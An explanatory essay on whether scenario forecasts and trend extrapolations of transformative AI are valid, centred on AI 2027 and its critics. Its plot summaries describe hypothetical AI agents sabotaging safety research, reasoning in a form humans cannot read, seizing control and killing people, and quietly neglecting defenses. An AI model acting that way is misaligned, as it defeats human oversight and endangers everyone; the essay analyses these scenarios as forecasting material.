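# The validity of scenario forecasts and trend extrapolations of transformative AI

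## What is being forecast, and what would make a forecast valid

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence whose effect on the world would be comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Nobody knows when it will arrive, or whether it will, but forecasters put dates on it, and those dates shape expectations in research, industry and government. Two methods get most of the attention. Some forecasters write a scenario: a detailed, dated story of how the technology arrives and what happens next. Others extrapolate. They take something measurable, such as the amount of calculation that goes into training an AI model, and extend its past growth until it reaches a level they equate with general intelligence. (Expert surveys and prediction markets also produce dates, but they pool opinions and mostly leave the reasoning out.)

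As of December 2026, people still disagree about whether either method works. In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published the best-known scenario, *AI 2027*, which describes a 2027 in which AI takes over AI research and then quickly surpasses human ability. Their expected dates moved later for a while, but on November 10, 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, went back to expecting automated AI research in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown.

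Eleven days later, Naam (2026) reached the opposite conclusion in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which compared the charts behind such forecasts with figures from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs in the companies' own work. The charts plot a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Naam calculated that at 80% success, the charts imply a horizon 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam calls current capabilities impressive but objects that forecasters use the charts to predict the automation of work that the charts don't measure.

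### What counts as arrival

Part of the quarrel is about what is supposed to arrive. Holden Karnofsky, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, gave "transformative AI" its usual meaning. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it as AI that brings about a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. That leaves a lot to judgment, as Karnofsky admitted, so the essay also lists three more specific ways to qualify:

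- AI could do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing some other technology that drives such a transition.
- It could do the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or more than half of all wages, at roughly what people cost.
- It could drive the transition directly, for instance as surveillance or weapons technology.

Any one of these is enough, and none of them requires a machine that can do everything a person can.

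The definition sets a very high bar. Open Philanthropy later reported that most people who encountered it took it to mean something much smaller, like the "fourth industrial revolution" discussed at business conferences. Open Philanthropy charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history, and they changed much more after the industrial revolution than they did because of the Black Death or the two world wars. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) applied the same standard to the AI of its day and found that the effects on business and surveillance fell far short.

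Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most cognitive work, though definitions vary. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organization RAND that language models drafted and the human authors checked, collects several. OpenAI's charter refers to systems that can do most economically valuable work. One group of researchers compares models with a well-educated adult across ten cognitive domains, and on that scale GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. Superintelligence is AI that is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

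Either transformative AI or AGI could come first. Karnofsky gives the example of an AI that reads the scientific literature, generates hypotheses and designs experiments. It could speed up science enough to transform the world while remaining very bad at most other jobs, in which case transformative AI would arrive without AGI. AGI could also exist for a time without transforming the world, if a company had it in its laboratory and hardly anyone outside had begun to use it.

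Many recent forecasts aim at milestones inside AI companies, because their authors expect the larger changes to start there. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, uses three:

- An Automated Coder, as AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines it, is AI for which a leading company would sooner lose its human software engineers than lose AI for coding.
- A Superhuman AI Researcher is AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.
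- Top-Expert-Dominating AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

Milestones with similar names can differ. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports strong progress toward "an automated AI researcher" by March 2028, but describes a system that works under human supervision. This is a weaker milestone than a Superhuman AI Researcher, so the two dates are not competing forecasts of the same milestone.

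The choice of target can move a forecast date by decades. In a 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median AI researcher gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, and a 50% chance of full automation of labor by 2116. Sarma and colleagues attribute the later date to deployment, since automating all labor requires installing the machines. But Grace and colleagues told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, in both cases. Some of the 69-year gap therefore probably comes from wording alone, which is a reason for caution in quoting either year.

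Still, having a technology is different from using it. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, when products and workflows widely include it, and when it measurably changes the economy or the balance of power. After American factories began adopting electricity, two to four decades passed before productivity rose across the sector. Software spreads faster, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, but trying a chatbot is much easier than rebuilding a factory. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs before 2045 could both be right.

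This affects how to read *AI 2027* and its successors, because a Superhuman AI Researcher is a capability inside a company. It takes a further argument to conclude that an industrial revolution will follow, and some people who take AI very seriously reject that argument. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think society will change only as fast as people and organizations do. They could accept the forecasters' date for automated research and still expect a much slower transformation.

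### A dated story and an extended trend

To extrapolate a trend, a forecaster picks a measure of AI, plots its past values against time, fits a curve, chooses a value to represent the target, and finds the date when the curve reaches it. One common measure is compute, the amount of calculation used to train or run a model. A refinement, effective compute, is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms since a reference date. Other measures, such as the time horizon, come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule.

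If a quantity doubles at a steady rate, the arithmetic takes one line. Call its present value H, the target value T and the doubling time d. The wait is then

d × log₂(T / H).

Under steady exponential growth, a large error in the target causes only a moderate error in the forecast date, which is a large part of the appeal of extrapolating the trend. Suppose AI can now handle five-hour tasks and the forecaster's target is a 160-hour task, about a month of work. The target is 32 times longer, or five doublings away, which takes two and a half years at six months per doubling and twenty months at four. If the target should have been 640 hours, four times as long, reaching it takes only two more doublings, or one more year at the slower rate.

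The recipe can't produce an account of what happens next. Scott Alexander, who helped write the AI 2027 scenario, summarizes its plot in the Astral Codex Ten post *Introducing AI 2027*. Coding agents speed up AI research in 2027, and superintelligence follows by early 2028. China steals the leading American model. Both countries cut corners on safety in the race that follows, and by about 2029 machines run most of the economy. Events like the theft can't be derived from a curve of training compute, so the writers had to reason about what governments and companies would do, and then commit to one version.

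Forecasters take the date from the trend and the consequences from the story. The story can also affect the trend. In *AI 2027*, the central event, AI doing AI research, makes the trend steeper, which is why AI goes from human-level to far beyond it in months. Errors in the two parts therefore have different effects. The date of superintelligence may hardly change if China never steals the model, but the whole timeline would be wrong if AI turned out to be poor at research.

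Five works show the range of these forecasts. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report used the computing power of the human brain to estimate how much compute transformative AI would need, and its median arrival date was about 2050. Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 blog post "What 2026 Looks Like" narrated the next five years, well before ChatGPT existed. Tom Davidson's 2023 model estimated how fast progress might be once AI begins to speed up AI research. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) extrapolated the growth in effective compute from GPT-2 to GPT-4 a few years forward and concluded that AGI by 2027 was plausible. *AI 2027* (2025) combined an extrapolated date with a full narrative.

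### Why "2027" was never a simple prediction

A careful forecaster gives a probability distribution rather than a single year. The distribution divides 100% of the forecaster's belief among all possible outcomes, including that the event never happens. People then reduce it to one number, such as the median or the mode. The median is the year by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened, and the mode is the single most likely year.

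The mode and median of a forecast can be far apart. A forecaster might give an event a 20% chance of happening in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 8% in 2030, with the remaining 47% spread thinly over later years and the possibility that it never happens. The mode is 2027, but the median is 2030, when the running total first passes one half. Forecasts of new technology often have this lopsided shape, because the arrival date has a lower limit but no upper limit.

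*AI 2027* had this problem. The year in its title was the team's mode, and their medians were later. During the writing, Kokotajlo's median moved from 2027 to 2028, and other members had medians running into the early 2030s. Astral Codex Ten suggested treating the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning roughly that the team saw a one in five chance of things going at least that fast. The team itself is a little imprecise about what the dates represent. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said that the scenario's main points were what the team thought most likely, and that one could debate whether the dates were medians or modes.

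AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* objected to newspapers comparing the scenario's 2027, which was a mode, with medians the authors gave later. The group conceded that it had not reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently. Finding out whether these forecasters have changed their minds requires comparing their earlier and later medians for the same milestone.

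### Four tests

"Valid" can mean several things here, and a forecast may do well on one and badly on another.

Naam's criticism concerns whether the measure captures the thing being forecast, which researchers who design tests call construct validity. Kapoor and colleagues make a related criticism. They point out that most evaluations of AI's research ability use tasks whose success is easy to check, and they see a growing gap between performance on those tasks and on open-ended work. When they had AI agents produce whole research papers, expert reviewers rejected the results. The forecasters concede some of this. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, wrote that it is unclear what time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does. The second doubt is more serious, because an extrapolation can still be useful if T is off by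 a factor of four, but the formula gives no date if no value of T is high enough. Partly for this reason, they now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up the companies' software engineers.

Extrapolating a trend requires a reason to expect the assumed curve to continue. In 2016 Karnofsky thought forecasters had little to go on. He considered the falling price of computers as powerful as a brain the most relevant trend, but thought it had very limited bearing on what AI could do. Forecasters now have better evidence. Compute trends follow from the economics of hardware, and scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that predict a model's error from its size, data and compute, have held up with some regularity. But forecasters still disagree about the shape of the curve. Some expect superexponential growth, in which the doubling time gets shorter, while others see no good reason to. Exponential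 and superexponential curves can both fit the same few years of data and yet give very different dates.

An obvious test of forecasts is whether past ones came true, and some near-term results are available. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that progress on the scenario's quantitative measures had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to roughly 75%. Other forecasters have underestimated progress. In January 2026, the best model had a time horizon of about five hours at a 50% success rate. That month Cotra, who now works at METR, the organization that measures time horizons, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest horizon any model would have by the end of the year, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. By early March a new model had been measured at about 12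 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, judged the forecast much too conservative. The measurement was very noisy, though, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

We can't learn much about AGI from either case, and nobody has a record of predicting it correctly. Single probabilities are also hard to grade. In 2016, Karnofsky gave transformative AI at least a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years, but the outcome by 2036 won't show whether that estimate was sensible. We can judge a forecaster's probabilities only across many predictions. If they are well calibrated, events given a 70% chance should happen about 70% of the time.

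A forecast can help people make decisions even if its date is wrong. Karnofsky's 10% estimate was enough to help make AI risk a priority for a large funder. Sarma and colleagues want governments to treat AGI forecasts the way defense planners treat a crisis over Taiwan, preparing for the event without first agreeing on its probability. They add that a probability alone is of little help, because an official who knows that an event has a 20% chance of happening still doesn't know whether a given policy would change that. A good scenario may be more helpful, since it shows who would have to make which decisions, and when.

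But this last test is the easiest to pass, and even well-made fiction could pass it. Kokotajlo and colleagues make the Taiwan comparison themselves, and they value their scenario partly for the questions it made them notice. They also wrote that their goal was predictive accuracy, so usefulness alone can't show that their scenario succeeded.

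## The case for a detailed scenario, and the objection that detail is improbable

A vague prediction is more likely to come true than a detailed one, because every detail is another chance to be wrong. Kokotajlo and his co-authors wanted accuracy but still filled *AI 2027* with details, including the number of servers (25) from which Chinese agents copy a stolen model.

### The plot

The story centers on OpenBrain, a fictional company invented to avoid singling out a real one. OpenBrain builds AI mainly to speed up its own AI research, so each model helps make the next. Kokotajlo and colleagues measure that help with a "progress multiplier". A multiplier of 3 means the company makes as much algorithmic progress in one week as it would in three weeks without AI. They estimate that about half of AI progress comes from better algorithms and the other half from compute, which keeps growing at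 its usual rate.

| Date in the story | Model | What it can do | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | Solves well-specified coding problems, but needs careful management | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | Nearly matches the top human experts at designing and running experiments | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | Codes better and much faster than the best human | 4 |
| June 2027 | Agent-3, after more training | Does most of the company's research | 10 |
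| September 2027 | Agent-4 | Beats every human at AI research | 50 |

AI 2027 calls Agent-3 a superhuman coder, a stricter milestone than the Automated Coder its authors use now. It estimates that human researchers working alone would need about three and a half years to get from there to AI that beats people at all AI research tasks. But in the scenario AI does much of the work, and its speed-up of research is assumed to rise from 5 times to 25 times along the way. The average speed-up is about ten, which shortens three and a half years to roughly four months. In the scenario, superintelligence arrives in December 2027.

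Meanwhile China has stolen Agent-2, so OpenBrain is only a few months ahead. Agent-4 turns out to be misaligned, meaning it has goals its developers didn't intend. Staff notice signs that it is sabotaging their safety research, someone leaks a memo about this to the *New York Times*, and a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down.

The story has one ending for each result of the committee's vote. If the committee votes to race on, Agent-4 builds a successor that serves its own goals, meaning Agent-4's, and people give the successor increasing control because it is so capable. Robots build factories that build more robots. The American and Chinese AIs, both misaligned, arrange a sham peace under a jointly designed system, which kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030. If the committee votes to slow down, OpenBrain switches to a safer way of building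 AI and gets its systems to share human goals, though with only a few months' lead it can't be sure it has succeeded. Even then, a few dozen executives and officials end up with most of the power. The authors thought the race ending was more likely.

### Where the story and its date came from

Four people wrote the content. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, led the project. Eli Lifland, who ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of a RAND forecasting competition, wrote the first draft in early 2024. Thomas Larsen, the founder of an AI policy group, joined around mid-2024. Romeo Dean, a Harvard student, worked part-time on the chip and security forecasts. Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging.

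Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the story one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025. When they reached an ending, they scrapped the draft and started again. They say that they weren't trying to reach any particular ending, and that they wrote the race version first. More than 100 people commented on drafts. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, one of the reviewers thanked on the website, later wrote a scathing critique, *The "AI 2027" Scenario*.

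The team also drew on about 25 war games. As AI Futures Project's *About Us* explains, 8 to 14 people play for four hours, starting from the story's April 2027, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen it. The team starts there because it considers this the last point in the story that feels anywhere close to a robust prediction. Most games end with superintelligence, but by very different routes. The AI follows human intentions in some games and is misaligned in others, China sometimes invades Taiwan, and a few games escalate to a world war. We can't learn from role-playing how likely any of these outcomes is, but the team knew from its games that the second half of its plot was one of many possible continuations.

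*AI 2027* was published with several research supplements. Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, credits these with turning a cool story into a research-backed contribution. The story partly illustrates research that came first. The compute forecast went more or less directly into the text. For the AIs' goals, the authors listed several hypotheses and used the one they found most likely.

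The team set the story in 2027 because that was Kokotajlo's median for AGI when they began writing. As Lifland recalled on AXRP, Kokotajlo thought that AI was already very good at most things except long tasks, that companies had barely begun to train it on those, and that a few more orders of magnitude of such training might be enough. The formal timelines model came later, and Lifland described it as mainly an explanation of the team's reasoning. When Kokotajlo's median moved to 2028, the team kept the original date, partly because 2027 was still the mode and partly, as Alexander admitted on Astral Codex Ten, because changing it would have been annoying.

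The model is therefore not independent evidence for 2027, since the people who built it had already set a story in that year. But it did more than justify a conclusion they had already reached, because building it helped change their forecasts. In mid-2024, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027 and Lifland's was 2035. According to AI Futures Project, working on the model helped move Kokotajlo's later and Lifland's earlier, and by April 2025 their medians were 2028 and 2031, five years closer together than before.

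At publication, Kokotajlo expected AGI about a year later than in the story, and Lifland three or four years later. The superhuman coder appears in March 2027 in the story, but the authors' median forecasts for it ranged from 2028 to 2030. None of them thought AI was more likely than not to progress as fast as it does in the story.

### What the detail is for

Even if none of the authors expected the story to come true on schedule, writing it in detail could expose gaps in their thinking. It is easy to say that governments would step in, or that researchers would solve the safety problem in time, without noticing how much else has to go right. Lifland told AXRP that the team spent some time trying to write a good ending in which making AI safe takes longer than two or three months. They couldn't come up with one that seemed realistic, because the geopolitical assumptions were too hard to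 believe. This shows only what five people found plausible, but they learned it by trying to write the ending.

Detail also lets readers find gaps that would be hard to spot in a bare forecast of AGI by 2027. In the slowdown ending, people catch Agent-4 and lock the memory that its copies share. Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI risk, asked why such a capable system would let this happen. In a reply that AI Futures Project reprinted, Kokotajlo called this a good objection and offered some possible explanations, for instance that Agent-4 might be brilliant at AI research and bad at corporate politics. Kokotajlo added that anyone who still expected Agent-4 to get its way, as it does in the race ending, could take this as an objection to the slowdown ending.

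The team also wanted people to disagree with them in public. Lunt, in *My AI Predictions for 2027*, quotes Alexander's hope that readers would say "no, that's totally wrong" and write their own version, and then does roughly that. The team offered $100 for finding errors, at least $250 for changing their minds on an important forecast, and $2,500 for a good rival scenario. In one early response, by a writer called Yitzi, a stock market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protests delay the intelligence explosion until the next decade. But a year later Lifland was disappointed with the responses overall. Almost a million people had visited the website within weeks, but few of them had written a rival scenario of any quality.

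Finally, specific claims let people check later who was right. Kokotajlo told Jasmine Sun in an interview that this distinguishes scenario forecasts from science fiction, because most fiction exists to entertain or to prove a point, whereas a scenario forecast is an attempt to predict what will happen. For example, the researcher Jan Kulveit bet the *AI 2027* team $800 against $100 that, as of April 2028, their scenario will have proved less accurate than Kokotajlo's 2021 post "What 2026 Looks Like".

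Another advantage Lifland mentioned is that the danger feels more pressing and real in a story than in an abstract argument. This is true, and it also worries critics who know the psychology of prediction.

### Why a good story seems more likely than it is

Two events can't be more likely to happen together than either one is to happen at all. For example, a diplomatic crisis must be at least as likely as an invasion of Poland that leads to a diplomatic crisis, because the crisis happens in both cases. People often judge the combination to be more likely, a mistake the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1983) called the conjunction fallacy in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*.

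Their best-known example is a question about Linda, a fictional philosophy graduate with a strong concern for social justice. Of 142 students, 85% judged Linda more likely to be a bank teller and an active feminist than to be a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman also questioned 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were professional analysts, many of whom used scenarios in their own work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations in the same year. The geometric mean of the answers, which a few very high guesses affect less than an ordinary average, was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together.

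A second pair of questions gave a similar result. Forecasters put the chance of a 30% fall in American oil consumption at 0.22%, but at 0.36% when the question also included a dramatic rise in oil prices. In both pairs, the added event supplies a cause for the other. An invasion of Poland, for example, makes it easier to imagine why two superpowers would suddenly break off relations. Each forecaster saw only one version, so they had no chance to compare the two and notice the inconsistency.

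*AI 2027* explains the causes of the events it describes. A reader who would dismiss "superintelligence by the end of 2027" as a bare claim may find it believable after following the story from Agent-1 to Agent-4, although the full story is necessarily less likely than the bare claim. Marcus cites the Linda problem for this reason and argues that the scenario persuades through narrative technique rather than forecasting.

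Lifland agreed on AXRP that vaguer claims are more likely to be true, and said the team wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at its level of detail. He gave the misaligned AI's goals as an example of a detail he thought unlikely, and recalled putting their probability at perhaps 10% or 20%. Any goals that specific would have been improbable, but the story had to give the AI some goals.

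### How improbable is it?

Marcus tried to estimate the probability of the whole scenario. He assumed that it requires eight independent events, each with a 5% chance, which gives a probability of 0.05⁸, or about 4 in 100 billion. He concluded that being hit by an asteroid is vastly more likely.

I'd be out of place asking for precision in a blog post's arithmetic, but the inputs do all the work here.

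Marcus calls 5% generous but doesn't estimate any of the eight steps separately. Multiplying eight probabilities of 50% gives 0.4%, and using 80% instead gives 17%, which is more than four billion times the result Marcus gets with 5%.

The assumption that the steps are independent matters just as much. Take a story with ten steps, each 80% likely. If they are independent, the chance that all ten happen is

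0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11%.

Now suppose that the steps share a common cause. Perhaps AI research responds well to automation, in which case each step has a 97% chance, or perhaps it responds badly, in which case each has a 63% chance. If the two cases are equally likely, each step taken alone is still 80% likely, because 80 is halfway between 97 and 63. But the chance of all ten is now

½ × 0.97¹⁰ + ½ × 0.63¹⁰ ≈ ½ × 74% + ½ × 1% ≈ 37%.

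The story has become more than three times as likely, even though no single step has become more likely. It can't be more likely than its least likely step, so its probability is at most 80%, however closely the steps are linked.

We also learn more from early results when steps share a cause. If the first five steps happen, we are probably in the favorable case, and the chance that the other five all happen rises to 78%. With independent steps, it would stay at 33%. If the first step fails, the chance that we are in the favorable case drops from 50% to under 8%.

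Parts of *AI 2027* do seem to be linked in this way. Lifland told AXRP that the team considers the time until AI automates coding and the time from there to superintelligence closely correlated, because both depend on how much capability each unit of compute and research produces. But whether Chinese spies succeed in February 2027 has little to do with the returns to AI research. Some steps may even make others less likely, since the alarming progress that makes superintelligence likely in 2027 also gives governments more reason to stop it. Marcus's multiplication therefore gives far too low a probability for the technical core of the story, but it is closer to the right method for its politics.

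Marcus's better argument is about delay. Each stage of the story depends on the one before, so if any stage is late, everything after it is late too. This can be true even if no step is unlikely, and the authors largely accept it. Replying to Yitzi's scenario, AI Futures Project imagined a 30% chance each of a market crash, a war over Taiwan and public unrest. A story made only of likely events would leave out all three. But if they are independent, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. A story in which nothing goes wrong therefore also depends on several things all being true, which is one reason the authors' median forecasts were later than the dates in their story. Progress in 2025 was slower than predicted, which is consistent with this argument.

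Lifland noticed the same problem from the writer's side. If a very strange event has a 3% chance each month, a writer who always picks the most likely outcome for the month will never include one, even though the chance of at least one over two years is about 52%. Lifland thinks the team probably should have included more of these events, though that would have given critics more to mock.

### Which futures are similar enough?

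Any future is improbable if you describe it in enough detail, including the one that will happen. Defenders of scenarios therefore say that a scenario represents many similar futures, which can be likely as a group even if each one is unlikely. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, suggested reading *AI 2027* as a claim that AI development will roughly follow the path it describes, though many of the details are unlikely, and Lifland thought that was about right.

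This is a fair reply, but it works only if someone says which futures belong to the family. Otherwise almost any future with powerful AI could count as a success. Lifland named timing, misalignment and government involvement as the points the team tried hardest to get right. In the story, Agent-3 also stops reasoning in written words and passes its internal state directly from one step to the next. This carries perhaps a thousand times more information, but people can't read it. Kokotajlo and colleagues comment that another method could replace this one without changing the story much. But if AIs still reason in mostly honest English when they automate research, they say, people will notice misalignment much more easily, and the story would be "importantly different and more optimistic". They therefore treat unreadable reasoning as essential to the scenario, whichever method produces it.

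The family of futures shrinks quickly with each added requirement. Many include a jump from automated coding to superintelligence within a year or two, at some date. Far fewer have that jump in 2027, which the authors thought less likely than not. Fewer still end in extinction. Lifland puts the chance that a misaligned AI would kill all humans below 50%, even if it were able to. Pointing to the many futures with a fast jump therefore doesn't defend the story's ending.

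A published list of these families, with a probability for each, would have helped. The forecast includes probability distributions for the capability milestones, which anyone can score. For the rest of the plot, whether events are "similar enough" is a matter of opinion, so the Kulveit bet relies on a panel of judges to decide which of two scenarios was more accurate.

### Objections to the plot itself

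Marcus also complains that the story never explains how each new Agent comes about. He says "neuralese", the scenario's name for the unreadable reasoning, might as well be warp drive. This is unfair to the text, which explains the idea, cites a 2024 paper from Meta that implemented it, and says leading companies probably hadn't adopted it because it makes training less efficient for too small a gain. But the scenario lacks a strong reason to think that researchers will fix this by early 2027, so its forecast that they will is closer to a guess.

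Marcus's objection about training data is stronger. AI companies can generate as many practice problems in mathematics and coding as they need because a computer can check the answers. Nobody knows how to do this for questions such as what a 30% tariff would do to the world economy. Kokotajlo and colleagues address this by supposing that in early 2027 their models become good enough to judge subjective work. They assert this in about one sentence, though it is a crucial step because research involves a lot of judgment that a computer can't check.

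In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues that humanity's defeat is much less certain than the race ending suggests. He expects things to take longer than in the scenario, but sets the timeline aside. He thinks a biological attack probably wouldn't wipe people out so cleanly. In the scenario, AI covers forests and fields with factories by 2030, and if the strongest AI can do that, the second-strongest should be able to fit buildings with air filters and sensors. People might even wear devices that make and inject treatments for new infections on the spot.

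Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, concedes that real events would probably be messier than the story and that the team was under pressure to keep things simple and short. But Kokotajlo argues that someone would have to build the defenses Buterin describes, and by 2028 in the story every superintelligence is misaligned. Those systems could quietly neglect whichever defenses would stop them, without arousing enough suspicion for anyone to act. A rival company with a trustworthy AI could help, but Kokotajlo expects making an AI trustworthy to set a company back by more than three months, and fears that a six-month lag would be fatal.

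Another commenter, Abram Demski, thought the bioweapon hardly mattered, because a superintelligence would probably find a better method than any people can think of. That may well be true, but it makes the ending very hard to argue with. If the reply to every refuted method is that there would be another, the authors gain nothing by describing one in detail.

The exchange with Buterin went better because it revealed a more basic disagreement. Buterin's defenses could work if several AIs are competing and at least one is on humanity's side, but they fail if power is already concentrated in a few misaligned systems. In the comments, Tom Davidson, who built the 2023 takeoff model, argued that an AI takeover would have to wait years for factories and robots, so a trustworthy AI six months behind would still have time to help. Davidson saw this as a reason not to merge the leading AI projects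 into one. Kokotajlo asked Buterin to write a rival scenario of three to five pages, showing who builds the defenses and when, and predicted that the attempt would run into trouble.

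## Scenarios as planning tools rather than predictions

Kokotajlo and his co-authors offered *AI 2027* as a prediction, so readers can fairly ask how likely it is. Many people who write scenarios for governments and companies would find the question misguided. They write several contrasting futures, don't say which is likeliest, and use the set to test plans. A policy that works well in one future and fails badly in three others needs changing. On this view, a scenario succeeds if it leads to better plans, even if the events in it never happen.

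### Shell and the oil crisis

The oil company Royal Dutch/Shell made scenario planning famous. Pierre Wack, who directed Shell's scenario work from 1971 to 1981, recounted in *Scenarios* (1985) that the company had relied on a six-year planning system that assumed conditions would continue much as before. He didn't think better forecasts would solve this, because forecasts tend to work while the world is stable and fail at the major shifts, when companies need them most.

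The early scenarios were little help. The planners made four scenarios for France by combining two obvious uncertainties, the supply of natural gas and the government's control of the oil market. The scenarios led only to obvious and conflicting strategies.

The planners made more progress by asking what was already settled. They studied each oil-exporting country and found none that had both large reserves and a good use for all the money it would earn by pumping them quickly. They therefore expected the exporters to hold back production and the price to jump. In September 1972 they showed Shell's top managers one family of scenarios with a supply crisis in 1975 and another in which supply somehow stayed sufficient.

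Shell's planners included the second family of scenarios mainly to show managers how much their usual plans assumed. The "three-miracles" scenario, for instance, required large oil discoveries in every region, exporters willing to drain their reserves to suit their customers, and no wars or accidents. Shell's exploration staff gave a 30% chance of finding enough oil in each region separately, but only a very small chance of finding it in all of them. Spelling out the steps made a comfortable future look less likely, which is the opposite of the effect of detail that Tversky and Kahneman found.

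Wack's account suggests that Shell's scenario planning did involve prediction, although Harvard Business Review (2013) says that such planning "has never really been about predicting the future". His team considered the crisis family of scenarios the most likely, and by 1973 it thought a disruption inevitable and dropped the second family. The team correctly forecast the crisis, which came in the autumn of 1973, but was off by about two years on the date. Shell's success is therefore mostly evidence that a good forecast helps, and only weak evidence that scenarios help when they are wrong. Even so, no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centers acted on the 1972 scenarios. Most companies that write scenarios have similar trouble turning them into decisions, according to the management magazine strategy+business.

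### Plans that do tolerably well everywhere

In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) argued that any small set of stories about the long term is bound to be wrong, and proposed using computers to generate hundreds to millions of scenarios. They designed their method, robust decision making, for what they call deep uncertainty, in which people don't know or can't agree on how the world works, how likely different futures are, or which outcomes are better. Planners who use it look for a plan that does reasonably well, compared with the alternatives, across a wide range of futures, rather than the best plan for the most likely one.

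Suppose a government is deciding how to prepare for AI that can automate AI research, which might arrive soon or decades from now. The table gives invented costs, in billions of dollars, for three plans, and these costs include the damage from being unprepared.

| Plan | Cost if AI comes soon | Cost if AI comes late | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 100 | 0 | 80 |
| Staged plan | 35 | 8 | 15 |
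| Crash program | 20 | 30 | 30 |

Regret is the difference between a plan's cost in a given future and the cost of the best plan for that future. Waiting is best if AI comes late, but it costs $80 billion more than the crash program if AI comes soon. The staged plan, which starts small and grows if AI advances quickly, is never the best, but it never costs over $15 billion more than the best. A planner who wants to limit regret can choose the staged plan without estimating any probabilities.

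Lempert and his co-authors demonstrated the method on sustainable development in the twenty-first century. They used a computer model to generate the futures and scored each strategy by four sets of values. No strategy that fixed environmental policy in advance was robust. The most promising strategy set ten-year environmental targets and adjusted policy every year to meet them, unless the costs rose too high. Lempert's team then had a group of RAND experts invent surprises to test this strategy, and described the few futures in which it would still do badly.

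This requires a model that can generate the right futures. Much of the dispute about AI is over what such a model should include, so a computer could produce a million futures that all share a mistake.

### Ten futures for AI

*The future of AI* presents a smaller set of scenarios, which people can read. It was published by the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank that wants policymakers to stress-test their policies. The think tank began with 25 factors that could change important decisions about AI. It cut these to nine by dropping factors that mainly act through others, as a public backlash does, or mainly follow from others, as job losses do. It turned each of the nine into a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold or whether a binding international safety agreement exists.

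Nine such questions have 2⁹ = 512 possible combinations of answers. The staff discarded those they judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy. They grouped the rest into about ten storylines and revised these with about 20 outside experts. The published version describes the futures along two axes: whether progress is fast or gradual, and whether one dominant developer or many competing ones control advanced AI. It has five core scenarios (Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off) with two endings each.

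In Plateau, companies run short of data and investment, and progress flattens by late 2026. The leading company then bets on one enormous training run. In one ending, the run disappoints, and cheap open models, which anyone can download and modify, help make useful AI widely available. In the other, the run succeeds, a rival releases an open model about as good, and hackers use a version without safeguards to attack businesses and local governments. An official who wants public services to rely on open models can see that the policy would work well in the first ending but contribute to a disaster in the second.

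Progress did not flatten by late 2026. The Centre had decided not to assign likelihoods, so this doesn't count against it as a forecaster. But a policymaker who still gave the Plateau scenario a fifth of their attention in December 2026 would be making a mistake, and scenarios without probabilities give no guidance on how much less attention Plateau now deserves.

### What RAND advises governments

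In their 2026 review for RAND, Sarma and colleagues advise officials to use AGI forecasts to structure scenarios rather than to optimize policy around a date. They also want governments to decide in advance what evidence would make them reconsider. For example, officials who assume AGI is far off should revise that assumption if AI can complete multiweek software projects on its own, or if it has substantially automated more than half of AI research.

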